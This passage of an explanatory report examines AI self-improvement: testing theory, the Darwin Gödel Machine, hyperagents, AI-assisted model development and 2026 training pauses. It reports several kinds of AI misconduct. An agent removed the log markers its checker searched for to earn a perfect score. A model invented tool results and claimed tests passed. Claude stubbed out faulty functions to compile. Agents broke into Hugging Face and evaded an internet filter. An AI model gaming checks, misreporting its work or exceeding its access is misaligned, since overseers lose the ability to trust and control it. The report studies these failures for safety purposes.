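As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose a gate with two checks. It accepts a change only if capacity stays below a limit that depends on the amount of data, and the error on a separate validation set falls by at least 2ε + τ. ε is the largest gap between measured and true error anywhere in the permitted family, and τ is a chosen margin. The old version's true error could be up to ε lower than measured and the new version's up to ε higher, so a change that passes still lowers the true error by at least τ.

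This rule keeps errors from accumulating. There might be a 99% chance that the validation set is representative for the whole permitted family at once. If it is, it is representative for every version the agent tries, so the total risk is 1% whether the agent tries 10 changes or 10,000, provided that the limit and the margin were fixed before anyone looked at the validation set. But the guarantee covers only average error on data from the same source. The test would not detect a model that became malicious on questions outside the validation set, as GPT-4o did after learning to write insecure code.

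The two-gate rule also limits how many changes the agent can make. If the agent's error starts at 30%, the lowest possible error is 10%, and every accepted change must lower the error by at least one percentage point, the agent can accept at most 20 changes. By design, then, the rule does not meet Scrivens's demand for unbounded progress. This is not necessarily a fault, because no system can make infinitely many improvements of a fixed size on a task with a best possible score.

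In one simulation, an agent that kept expanding reached a test loss (a measure of error) of 0.409, while one under the two-gate rule reached 0.350. A follow-up, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), examines whether a system that still performs well can become harder to correct. It compares a small model that stopped training at a set limit with one that trained 2.4 times as long. Accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%, but the gap between training and test loss rose from 0.030 to 0.058. The longer-trained model also gained slightly less from a fixed set of corrections. The error ranges overlap in both comparisons, and Wang, Dorchen and Jin present the study only as a toy illustration. They also say that an agent must not be able to rewrite its own gate.

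### Why large networks learn anyway

Modern neural networks seem to contradict this theory. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that an image-recognition network could memorise 50,000 pictures with randomly assigned labels, so its capacity was at least large enough to fit labels with no pattern. The same kind of network recognised new pictures well when trained on the correct labels. A network with a capacity of a billion would need about 10 trillion examples for the formula to guarantee a gap of at most one percentage point, yet networks of that size learn usefully from far fewer.

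Wang and colleagues reply that one oversized network may learn well, but that an agent that expands itself hundreds of times accumulates risk. Their evidence is the small simulations, since the theorem doesn't establish this claim. The theorem concerns a guarantee that covers every possible source of data, including the most misleading. An agent without that guarantee may still succeed on the data it meets.

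Developers can also measure how well a network has learned without knowing its capacity, by testing each version on new examples. With about 61,000 new examples per version, they have a 99% chance of measuring the error rates of all 1,000 versions in a series to within one percentage point. This number is the same whether the network has a hundred weights or a hundred billion. Capacity becomes a problem mainly when developers reuse examples, as when they choose between versions of a coding agent by their scores on a fixed benchmark.

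### Does testing have to grow exponentially?

The same point counters much of Turchin's argument that testing must grow exponentially with the number of variables. If a system passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests, developers can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses, however many states it has. Showing that it fails less than once in a million uses takes about 3 million tests. The number of tests depends on how rare a failure developers need to rule out, and the tests have to resemble the system's actual use. Scrivens also describes the number of examples needed to train a gate as growing exponentially, but the preprint's own formula is a power of the number of changes, *n*^(2*p*). With *p* = 2, doubling the number of changes requires 16 times as many examples, which is a steep increase but far from exponential.

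Random tests may miss a failure that needs an unusual combination of conditions, such as particular settings or inputs. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004), a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared failure reports from several kinds of software to find how many conditions real failures need. The table shows the share of failures that needed no more than a given number of conditions.

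| Software | One factor | Two or fewer | Three or fewer | Most factors in any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 4 |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 6 |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 6 |
| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 4 |

If each failure depends on only a few factors, testers don't have to try every state. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a device with 34 on-off switches, which has 2^34, or about 17 billion, settings. There are 5,984 ways to choose three switches and eight ways to set each three, so testers have 47,872 combinations to cover. But each test sets all 34 switches, so it covers 5,984 of these combinations. A well-chosen set of 33 tests covers every setting of any three switches, and a set of 85 covers every setting of any four.

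The number of tests needed also grows slowly with the number of switches. Even if testers set 34 switches at random, about 81 tests leave fewer than one combination of three switch settings untested on average. They need about 97 tests for 68 switches and about 237 for 34,000. This is strong evidence against the exponential estimate for ordinary software. It doesn't show that any program is free of faults, because there may be undiscovered failures that need seven or eight factors.

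### Where this fails for learned systems

Combinatorial testing needs a list of factors, each with a few possible values, and a language model's input doesn't come in that form. If a prompt has 1,000 positions and each can hold any of 100,000 tokens, covering every combination of tokens at just three positions takes at least 100,000³, or 10^15, tests. Testers can choose broader factors, such as the subject, the language and the user's apparent purpose, but they may leave out the one that matters. For example, Betley and colleagues built a trigger word into some models. The trigger is a single factor, but testers who don't know the word could easily miss it.

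Learned systems may also fail because many factors combine. Programmers mostly write conditions with a few parts, such as "if the file is open and the disk is full", which probably explains much of the NIST result. A unit in a neural network adds up many inputs, each of which may have little effect. Suppose a unit becomes active only when at least 80 of its 100 inputs are on. A set of tests that covers every combination of three inputs usually has about half the inputs on in each test, so it would almost certainly never activate the unit.

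Testers also need to know what the right result is. They can check a medical pump against the dose it is supposed to deliver, but a language model has no such specification, and the people or models that score its answers can make mistakes. Running more tests doesn't correct a scoring error, because every test repeats it.

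## Coding agents that rewrite their own code

Coding tasks are easier to score than most other language model tasks, because a program can run an agent's solution and check the result. They also suit experiments on self-modification, since an agent that gets better at editing code should also get better at editing its own. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this idea to build an agent that repeatedly rewrites its own harness, using tests instead of the Gödel machine's proofs.

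### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The starting agent is Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two tools. One runs commands, and the other views files or overwrites them whole. The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only this one, and repeats the following loop:

1. A selection program picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few working children.
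2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed, along with the parent's code and the task's official tests. It proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes that improvement into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten coding tasks. If it doesn't run or can no longer edit code, the system discards it.
5. A child that passes attempts 50 more tasks, and the strongest go on to a set of 200. The child joins the archive with its score, even if it did worse than its parent.

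If an agent solves a share α of its tasks and has *n* working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

Among agents without children, one that solves half of its tasks is about ten times as likely to be chosen as a parent as one that solves a fifth. Once the stronger agent has nine working children and the weaker one still has none, the two are about equally likely to be chosen. The gate is very lenient, because a child only has to work to pass it. A low score makes a child less likely to have descendants but doesn't exclude it.

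The agent can change its tools, its instructions and the way it organises its work. It can't change the models' weights, the tests, the prompt used to get improvements from o1, or the program that selects parents and maintains the archive. So the system modifies only the parts of an AI that are easiest to read, run and restore.

### What 80 rounds achieved

The starting agent solved 20.0% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects. After 80 rounds, each producing one new agent, the best agent solved 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which has shorter exercises in six programming languages, the success rate on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

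The changes behind these gains were ordinary engineering. The improved agents could view part of a file, replace one passage without overwriting the rest, make several attempts at a task, and use a model to choose the best one. Agent 24, from which many later agents descended, had a new command that replaces an exact passage of text and makes no change if the passage is missing or appears more than once. Agent 24's parent also wrote five tests for the command.

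Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three simpler versions. The Polyglot scores in the table are for the 50 tasks that guided the selection.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | Children able to edit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% | – |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% | – |
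| Always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

The last version also discarded broken children, but it built on the latest working agent however badly that agent scored, so bad changes stayed in place and the system barely improved. Building on the best agent so far produced about two-thirds of the full system's gain on both benchmarks. The rest came from also building on lower-scoring agents. Two agents in the winning line on SWE-bench scored below their own parents, so a gate that rejected every decline would have ended that line.

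The comparison is not quite even. The full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, while the first and last of the simpler versions cost about $10,000 each, presumably because fewer of their child agents reached the longer tests. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so at least that result seems repeatable.

### How much of the gain is real

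The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to select it but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both. Nearly a third of the apparent gain therefore came from picking an agent that happened to suit those 50 tasks. Choosing between many versions with the same examples usually inflates the winner's score.

SWE-bench Verified is also a poorer test than it seemed in 2025. OpenAI audited it and reported in February 2026 that some of its tests reject correct solutions and that leading models had been trained on some of its problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark flawed in September 2026. The starting agent and its descendants used the same model and faced the same faulty tests, so these flaws cast more doubt on the 50% figure than on whether the agents improved.

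Results with other tests and models are mixed. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. When the researchers switched its model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, while the starting agent solved 19.0% with the same model. But the harness from the Polyglot run barely raised two Claude models' scores on Polyglot, from 32.0% to 33.3% and from 35.6% to 36.8%. Differences that small on 225 tasks could easily be due to chance.

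Extra computing probably also explains some of the improvement, since the better agents cost more to run than the starting agent. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) cites an evaluation of similar systems which found that automatically evolved harnesses can overfit severely and may do no better than an agent simply given more computing time per task.

### How many changes went wrong

Of the 80 agents in the full SWE-bench run, 41 (51.3%) could still edit code. This is a very high failure rate for changes meant as improvements, especially since the program was small enough for o1 to read in full. At that rate, a system that overwrote its only copy with each change would have about one chance in 800 of still working after ten changes.

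These failures did little harm because the parent stayed in the archive, and the next round could start from it or from any other agent there. Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, but the first ten were enough to show that it was broken, and they cost perhaps $60.

Better agents also seem to make safer changes. When the starting agent wrote every change, 67.5% of the children were broken, compared with 49% when the evolving agents wrote their own. The evolved harnesses had more tools and more code, but the agents' better editing ability seems to have more than offset that. This is modest evidence against the idea that a system must get worse at changing itself as it grows. However, the figures are averages over whole runs, so they don't show whether breakages became more or less common as the code got longer.

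Children that worked but did slightly worse than their parents are harder to count, because the tests are noisy. If an agent solves 40% of tasks on average, its score on a sample of 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so one comparison between a parent and a child isn't enough to reliably distinguish a small drop in ability from bad luck.

### Raising the score without solving the problem

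In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in the agents. When its input gets very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes makes up a tool's output instead of running the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. The harness put special markers in the log around real tool use, and a checking program counted any of those markers in the model's own text as faked tool use.

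The system produced agents for 150 rounds. One scored 1.67 out of 2 after a series of changes that included better ways to detect and remove invented results. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two changes, but it had removed the log markers that the checking program searched for, against its instructions. The program therefore found nothing, although the original fault remained.

Objective hacking of this kind can happen without an intention to cheat. A comment in the agent's new code describes the change as a switch to a more structured log format, which could be ordinary tidying. But a search that generates many variants and favours high scores is likely to select any change that stops the checker from detecting problems, whatever the reason for it.

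The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and they report that hacking was more common when the functions were not hidden. Hiding them was not enough, because the agent controlled the log that the check relied on and so could defeat the check without seeing it. A more robust design would collect the evidence outside the editable code, for example in the program that runs the tools.

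*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about safety mechanisms in general. If a guardrail or permission check is part of the structure a system can modify, the optimisation process can change it too.

The main coding experiment had a similar possible weakness, because the model that proposed improvements could see the official tests and could have passed answers to the agents. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and changes by hand and found no sign that any agent had memorised solutions. They could do this because the changes were short passages of code, not weights.

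### Judging agents by their descendants

A change can lower an agent's score and still lead to better descendants, or raise the score without leading to any. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang, Piotr Piekos and others published in 2025, accounts for this when choosing which agent to modify. It pools each agent's test results with those of all its descendants, as Liu, Liu and colleagues explain in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026).

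The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agent to modify based on the success rate of each agent's family, meaning the agent and its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its children solve 20 of 100, while agent B solves 24 of 60 and its children solve 60 of 100. A scores higher than B, but A's family has solved 31% of its tasks and B's has solved 53%, so the system would usually modify B. The choice is partly random, and more so for families with few results.

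This rule partly addresses the risk that Wang, Dorchen and Jin analysed, that improvements can damage later learning. Its drawback is that the system can detect that a change was a dead end only after building on it.

The Mendel Gödel Machine keeps this selection rule but gives the agent more evidence before each change. The agent may see two of its own attempts at different tasks, or its own attempt and one by an agent from another family at the same task, instead of a single failure. Comparing the attempts narrows down the possible causes. If a failed task depends on five parts of the harness and one is faulty, an editor that picks a part at random has a 20% chance of choosing the right one. If the same fault also caused a second failure, and the two tasks share only two parts, picking between those two raises the chance to 50%.

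Liu and colleagues report that their system raised the Polyglot score of one of Alibaba's Qwen models from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the harness. They also prove that comparisons speed up improvement, but only in a theoretical model where each part has one correct setting regardless of the others. In a highly integrated system, the best setting for one part depends on the rest, so the proof leaves out the difficulty that matters most for the self-modification claim.

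### Making the improvement procedure editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the instructions for deciding what to improve. In *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the system can rewrite those instructions too. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that can modify both the task agent and itself.

They wanted a system that could improve at tasks other than coding. A coding agent that gets better at its task also gets better at modifying itself, but a poetry agent that writes better poems doesn't get better at editing its own program.

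The researchers tested hyperagents on two such tasks. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted an AI research paper. The other was to write a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot during training. The agents practised by writing reward functions for walking forward, and the final test was to write one that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table shows median test scores from five runs of 100 rounds, except for the starting agent and the human-designed solutions.

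| Version | Paper review | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

Both the archive and the editable meta agent clearly helped. But the zeros for paper review exaggerate the gain, because the starting agent scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format. The lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine is not statistically significant on either task. This is weak evidence either way, since with five runs the test can reach significance only if all five comparisons favour the same method.

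Making the improvement procedure editable brought no clear benefit for coding. Hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

The strongest evidence that hyperagents learned how to improve comes from a third task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. The researchers took hyperagents from the earlier runs, froze their meta agents and gave them 50 rounds to produce a grader. The median accuracy was 63%, compared with zero for the original meta agent. Moving only the meta agent to the new task worked almost as well, at 62%.

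In a longer experiment of 200 rounds, where the meta agents could keep changing, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 64% and those without it reached 61%. Experience evidently saved time but made no clear difference to the final result. The researchers say they have not shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

### A regression and how the system caught it

Some of the features the hyperagents added to themselves were for checking their progress. One hyperagent wrote a program to record each version's scores and calculate whether they were rising. Another feature was a written memory of what had worked and why.

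One of these memories records a change that went wrong. Version 64 predicted 61% of conference decisions correctly and accepted 53% of the papers. By version 66, accuracy had fallen to 52% and the hyperagent accepted 94% of the papers. According to the memory, the cause was an overcorrection in version 65. The next change gave the reviewer stricter criteria for rejection.

The fall in accuracy alone would have been weak evidence of a problem, because nine percentage points on 100 papers is not much larger than the noise. The acceptance rate of 94% was an unmistakable sign. A gate that measures several aspects of behaviour can therefore detect a bad change that would be uncertain from a single score.

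It is also a small counterexample to the checking premise, since the system extended its own checks as it grew. Those checks still depended on scores from an evaluation program that the hyperagents couldn't edit. In the main experiments, the hyperagents also couldn't change how parents were selected, although the researchers report early experiments where they could.

The agents ran in software containers with a restricted workspace, no general access to outside networks, and limits on time, memory and computing. The researchers withheld the final test tasks from the agents, logged every tool call and code change, and had people oversee the experiments. They acknowledge that withholding test tasks doesn't stop an agent from gaming the score it trains on.

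Zhou builds the fixed boundary into the design. One layer of the system plays text-based games, a second rewrites the first, and a third rewrites the second's strategy. The code that runs the third layer is frozen, and the agent can't change the scores or the choice of test games. The agents' average progress rose by 15 to 39 percentage points on four kinds of game but not at all on NetHack, a much harder one. Zhou attributes the failure to improve on NetHack to the limits of the underlying model and a lack of useful feedback, so the complexity of the harness was apparently not the obstacle.

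### Damage outside the measured score

Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in the agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine. This is reassuring about those agents, but they were selected by their coding scores. A change that made an agent less careful about security or less willing to refuse a dangerous request could have survived if it didn't affect the score. The agents also used a model from 2024, which was much less capable than the models of 2026.

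There is some evidence that such damage occurs. Lin and colleagues credit *Your Agent May Misevolve*, a 2025 study by Shao and others, with the first empirical evidence that agents can develop unsafe behaviour as they accumulate experience without guidance. This can happen without an attacker or a faulty edit. For example, a customer-service agent that learns from its ratings might find that refunds please people and start giving them to customers who aren't entitled to them. Judged by the ratings, each lesson it stored would look like an improvement.

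A coding agent can keep a fault even as it improves. Roesner and Kohno (2026) found in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that contamination from a benchmark often persists even after the agent has evolved further on clean benchmarks.

### What archives and rollback can protect

Keeping an archive of earlier versions is a good answer to the complexity argument when changes visibly break an agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved a great deal even though about half of its changes were broken, because a broken child did little harm and its parent remained available.

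Archives help much less with hidden damage, which an agent's descendants are likely to inherit. The archive still holds an undamaged ancestor, but developers have to discover the fault and work out when it appeared before they can choose the right version.

Small changes make that easier because a person can read and test each one separately. But the size of a change is a poor guide to its harm here too, since the agent that scored a perfect 2 had changed only a few dozen lines.

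Integration also affects how much developers lose when they undo a change. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that changes to the code around a model are usually easier to reverse than changes to its weights. If that code consists of separate tools, a programmer can delete a bad tool and keep the rest. But if 20 later changes depend on that tool, the programmer must either rework them or lose them all.

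Systems could undo their own self-modifications before language models existed. Ren and colleagues describe the success-story algorithm, which Schmidhuber and others developed in the 1990s. It backtracked through a system's changes to its own behaviour and undid them unless the system had earned reward faster since making them. Like an archive, this protects only against harm that shows up in the measured reward. Neither method can reverse what an agent has done outside its own code, such as sending a message or deleting a customer's data. Researchers avoided this problem in the coding experiments by keeping the agents in sandboxes.

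All of these recent systems also had a fixed outer layer that ran the tests, and the archives depended on it. The systems therefore show that an AI can change much of its harness with limited risk while a layer it can't edit tests the results, but not that it could safely change that layer too, or its own weights.

The cost of failed attempts may be the greatest obstacle to an AI changing its own weights or architecture. Discarding 39 of 80 agents was affordable for the Darwin Gödel Machine because each one cost a few hundred dollars or less to test. If each agent had needed $1 million of training, the 39 broken ones alone would have cost $39 million.

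## AI developers using their own models to build the next ones

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use their current models to help build the next ones, so a laboratory and its models together form a system that changes itself. The changes include those to the weights and the architecture, which coding agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't change. People are also part of this system, since they choose the goals, approve changes and can stop a training run.

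### What the models do and what people decide

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures, all of them self-reported.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| AI research work that Claude "leads" | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| Claude's choice of next research step beat the person's | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |

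The first row counts code that has become part of Anthropic's shared programs, a figure that The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* also reports. It is a poor measure of how important that code is. The second row comes from a September 2026 post by Anthropic, in which "leads" still means working under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so a bias in those models would affect the result. The third row comes from a summary by gentic.news, which reports that people still choose which problems matter and decide when an approach is a dead end.

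METR, an outside non-profit that assesses risks from AI, describes a similar division of labour in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), which draws on information from several companies. METR found that when progress is easy to verify, as in speeding up or rewriting an existing program, agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but that they were significantly weaker at strategic judgement.

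No AI system is publicly known to have redesigned its own network's architecture without people directing the work. Programs have searched for good architectures since the 2010s, but researchers set the goal and the building blocks, and the programs design networks other than their own. A laboratory would have commercial reasons to keep a new architecture secret, so the lack of reports is only moderate evidence that this hasn't happened.

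### A change that is easy to check

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is a coding agent that helped speed up the training of the models it runs on. It uses Gemini models to propose changes to code, then scores and selects the results in a loop much like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, but it improves other programs instead of its own code. One of these programs was a kernel, a low-level routine that performs a common calculation on a chip, in this case multiplying the large matrices used in training Gemini. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the multiplication into pieces. Google reported that the kernel ran 23% faster and that Gemini's training time fell by 1%.

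The second figure is much smaller because the kernel accounted for only about 5% of the training time. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to that part's share of the total time.

Checking a matrix multiplication is much easier than doing one. Suppose a kernel multiplies *A* and *B* and returns *C*. A checker can pick a random list *x* of zeros and ones and compare *A*(*Bx*) with *Cx*. If *C* is wrong, the two differ at least half the time, so 20 random lists leave less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing the mistake. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications and the 20 checks take about 60 million. (Real kernels round their results, so the checker has to allow small differences.)

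The amount of checking the kernel needs depends on the matrices it multiplies, not on the complexity of Gemini or of the search that found the kernel. But unlike a multiplication, a change to a model's training data has no single right answer, so a faster kernel doesn't show how safely a laboratory can make that kind of change.

### Rewriting the program that Claude Code runs on

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript software, including Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. In May 2026, Bun's founder used Claude to rewrite the whole program in another language, and he describes how in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026).

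The old version of Bun had 535,496 lines in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory by hand. Bun often crashed or leaked memory because code released memory too early, twice, or never. The compiler for Rust, the new language, rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs. Sumner estimates that the port would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. With a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, it took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing at Anthropic's public prices.

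He ran about 50 workflows, programs that hand out tasks to many copies of the model, with about 64 copies working at the busiest times. The work went as follows:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude wrote the result down as a guide. A workflow then worked out how long each piece of stored data had to stay in memory.
2. Claude translated three files as a trial, and then all 1,448.
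3. It split the code into about 100 modules, which meant removing circular dependencies, and fixed the roughly 16,000 compiler errors that this revealed.
4. It got Bun's commands to run one by one.
5. It ran the existing tests and fixed failures until every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

For most tasks, one copy of Claude wrote the code, two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong. One of them caught code that compiled cleanly but would have freed a block of memory while another library was still using it, then freed it again.

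Some of the early work went wrong in familiar ways. Copies of Claude sharing a folder disrupted one another by running commands that set aside or discarded changes. When asked to make the code compile, Claude replaced some faulty functions with empty stand-ins, which is objective hacking. It also wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both habits stopped within a few hours.

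The third step is relevant to the failure claim because the system made its own foundations more modular when it modified them. Sumner wanted the modules so that the code would compile faster, but the change still shows that a system can rewrite itself without becoming more tightly integrated each time.

### What the tests caught and what broke later

Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so they worked on the new version without translation. On one Linux system, the suite includes 60,624 tests and about 1.4 million checks. In the first full run on the company's test servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 did. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and he confirmed that the tests were really running before he accepted the port.

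The tests flagged changes as well as faults. One test checked that Bun gave an error when it read a file with 25,000 levels of nesting. The test failed because the new version used less memory for each level and could read the file.

By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, or things that worked in the old version but not in the new one. Sumner says his team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line both checked a condition and added a file to a list. Zig always ran that line, but Rust left it out of the released version, so a feature that automatically reloads web pages worked for Bun's developers and broke for some users.

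Another crash happened only because several faults combined. Claude had left a placeholder value in the code that stores long filenames, which cut the maximum number from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects reached the new limit, which exposed an old counting mistake that Claude had copied from the Zig version. Rust then stopped the program instead of letting it write past the end of a list. The combination resembles the accidents Perrow described, although stopping was safer than silently corrupting memory.

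Claude Code has run on the new Bun since version 2.1.181, released on 17 June, about five weeks after the port was complete. Sumner says it starts 10% faster on Linux but that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026), a programmer, examined his own copy of Claude Code in July and found a version of Bun that had not yet been generally released. Prisma, a database company, tested the new version for memory leaks and connection failures it had encountered in the old one, then put it into production.

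### Whether the tests were good enough

Andrew Kelley, who leads the Zig project, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) why anyone should trust Bun's tests to catch the bugs in a million new lines of code that no person had reviewed, when the same tests had missed a long list of bugs in the Zig version.

He is right that passing the tests doesn't show that the program is free of faults, as the 19 regressions show. People also read only part of the new code. Sumner read a lot of it, but even at 500 lines an hour, which is fast, one person would need about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, to read all 1,009,272 added lines. The AI reviewers were copies of the model that wrote the code, so they may miss some of the same faults.

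Bun's port from Zig to Rust only had to be at least as safe as the code it replaced. Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the port fixed, and 19 new ones that it introduced. After 2,000 builds of a test project, the old version was using 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one 609. Rust's compiler also checks the new code for memory errors in a way that the tests never could, and the old code had no such check. Sumner's team has since added automatic tests that continuously feed random input to Bun's file readers. After 100 billion runs, these tests had led to around 15 fixes, which people review.

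These counts come from the engineer who did the port, who works for Anthropic, and they include only faults noticed by July. *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), released in September, fixed another 202 issues, some of which may date from the port. Even so, someone would probably have noticed a serious fault in a program with more than 22 million downloads a month.

The port is therefore good evidence against the self-modification claim as it applies to ordinary software. At seL4's rate, proving Bun correct would have taken more than 1,200 person-years, yet tests, a strict compiler and one attentive engineer were enough to replace it safely. It is also not the only such port, since Anthropic reports that individual developers moved ten code packages to new languages within a month.

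The Bun translation is much weaker evidence about models. Sumner chose a close translation partly because he could check the new version against the old one. Wherever the two disagreed, one of them was probably wrong. A new model is supposed to behave differently from the last one, and nobody has a reference for checking whether the differences are correct.

### What happens to review when code gets cheap

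Sumner watched his workflows closely for most of 11 days, which few engineers can do for every change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company that tried to double its output with AI, giving its engineers AI tools without spending limits. The company sells business software and is not an AI laboratory. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the program.

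In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 each active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The total rose further because there were more developers.

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Total pull requests | 1.0 | 3.1 times as many |
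| Developers acting as reviewers | 1.0 | 1.5 times as many |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of changes tripled, so roughly nine times as many changes went without human review. On the same figures, people commented on about 1.7 times as many changes as before, so human review did not fall in absolute terms.

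Quality seemed to hold up. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The share of pull requests accepted fell from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues describe this as essentially flat, but it means the share not accepted rose from 9% to 15%.

None of these rates can show that the code is as good as before. An acceptance rate depends on how strict the reviewers are, so it can stay level while both the code and the reviewing get worse. The rate of undone changes can miss faults because someone has to notice a fault before undoing the change that caused it, and fewer people were looking. Developers also submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes, but without records of the original faults, He and colleagues can't tell whether the fixes repaired old code or new. They conclude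 that quality did not drop suddenly, which is the most the evidence can support. Slow damage, such as code that gets harder to understand each month, would not appear in these figures for a long time.

Other studies find the same pressure on reviewers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research on 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. It also cites a finding that many AI-written pull requests get no review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no evidence that reviewing with AI solves the problem of volume, although this may be because developers who already have too much to review are the ones who turn to AI. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says that human code review has become its bottleneck, as Amdahl's law predicts.

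### Stopping when something goes wrong

When laboratories change a model, besides reviewing code, they test the model repeatedly during and after training, release it to a few customers first, keep the previous model for rollback, and can halt training. OpenAI used several of these checks in 2026.

In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, starting with a limited set of organisations.

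OpenAI said that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, and resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

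The release check worked for the shelved model, because testing found a fault before the public could use it and the company accepted the lost revenue. The two pauses are less reassuring because they came after agents had already acted outside their limits. A model has to run while people train and test it, so it can do damage before anyone decides whether to accept it. The second incident came only about three weeks after the largest run restarted, so the measures taken over the summer evidently still let agents act outside their limits.

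Both pauses still depended on what Perrow would call loose coupling. Training a model takes weeks or months, and a company can stop in the middle without anything collapsing, whereas Spain's grid operators had seconds. Stopping is hard mostly because of competition. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown by all the leading laboratories. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and the head of the chip company Nvidia disagreed.

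### How fast development is going

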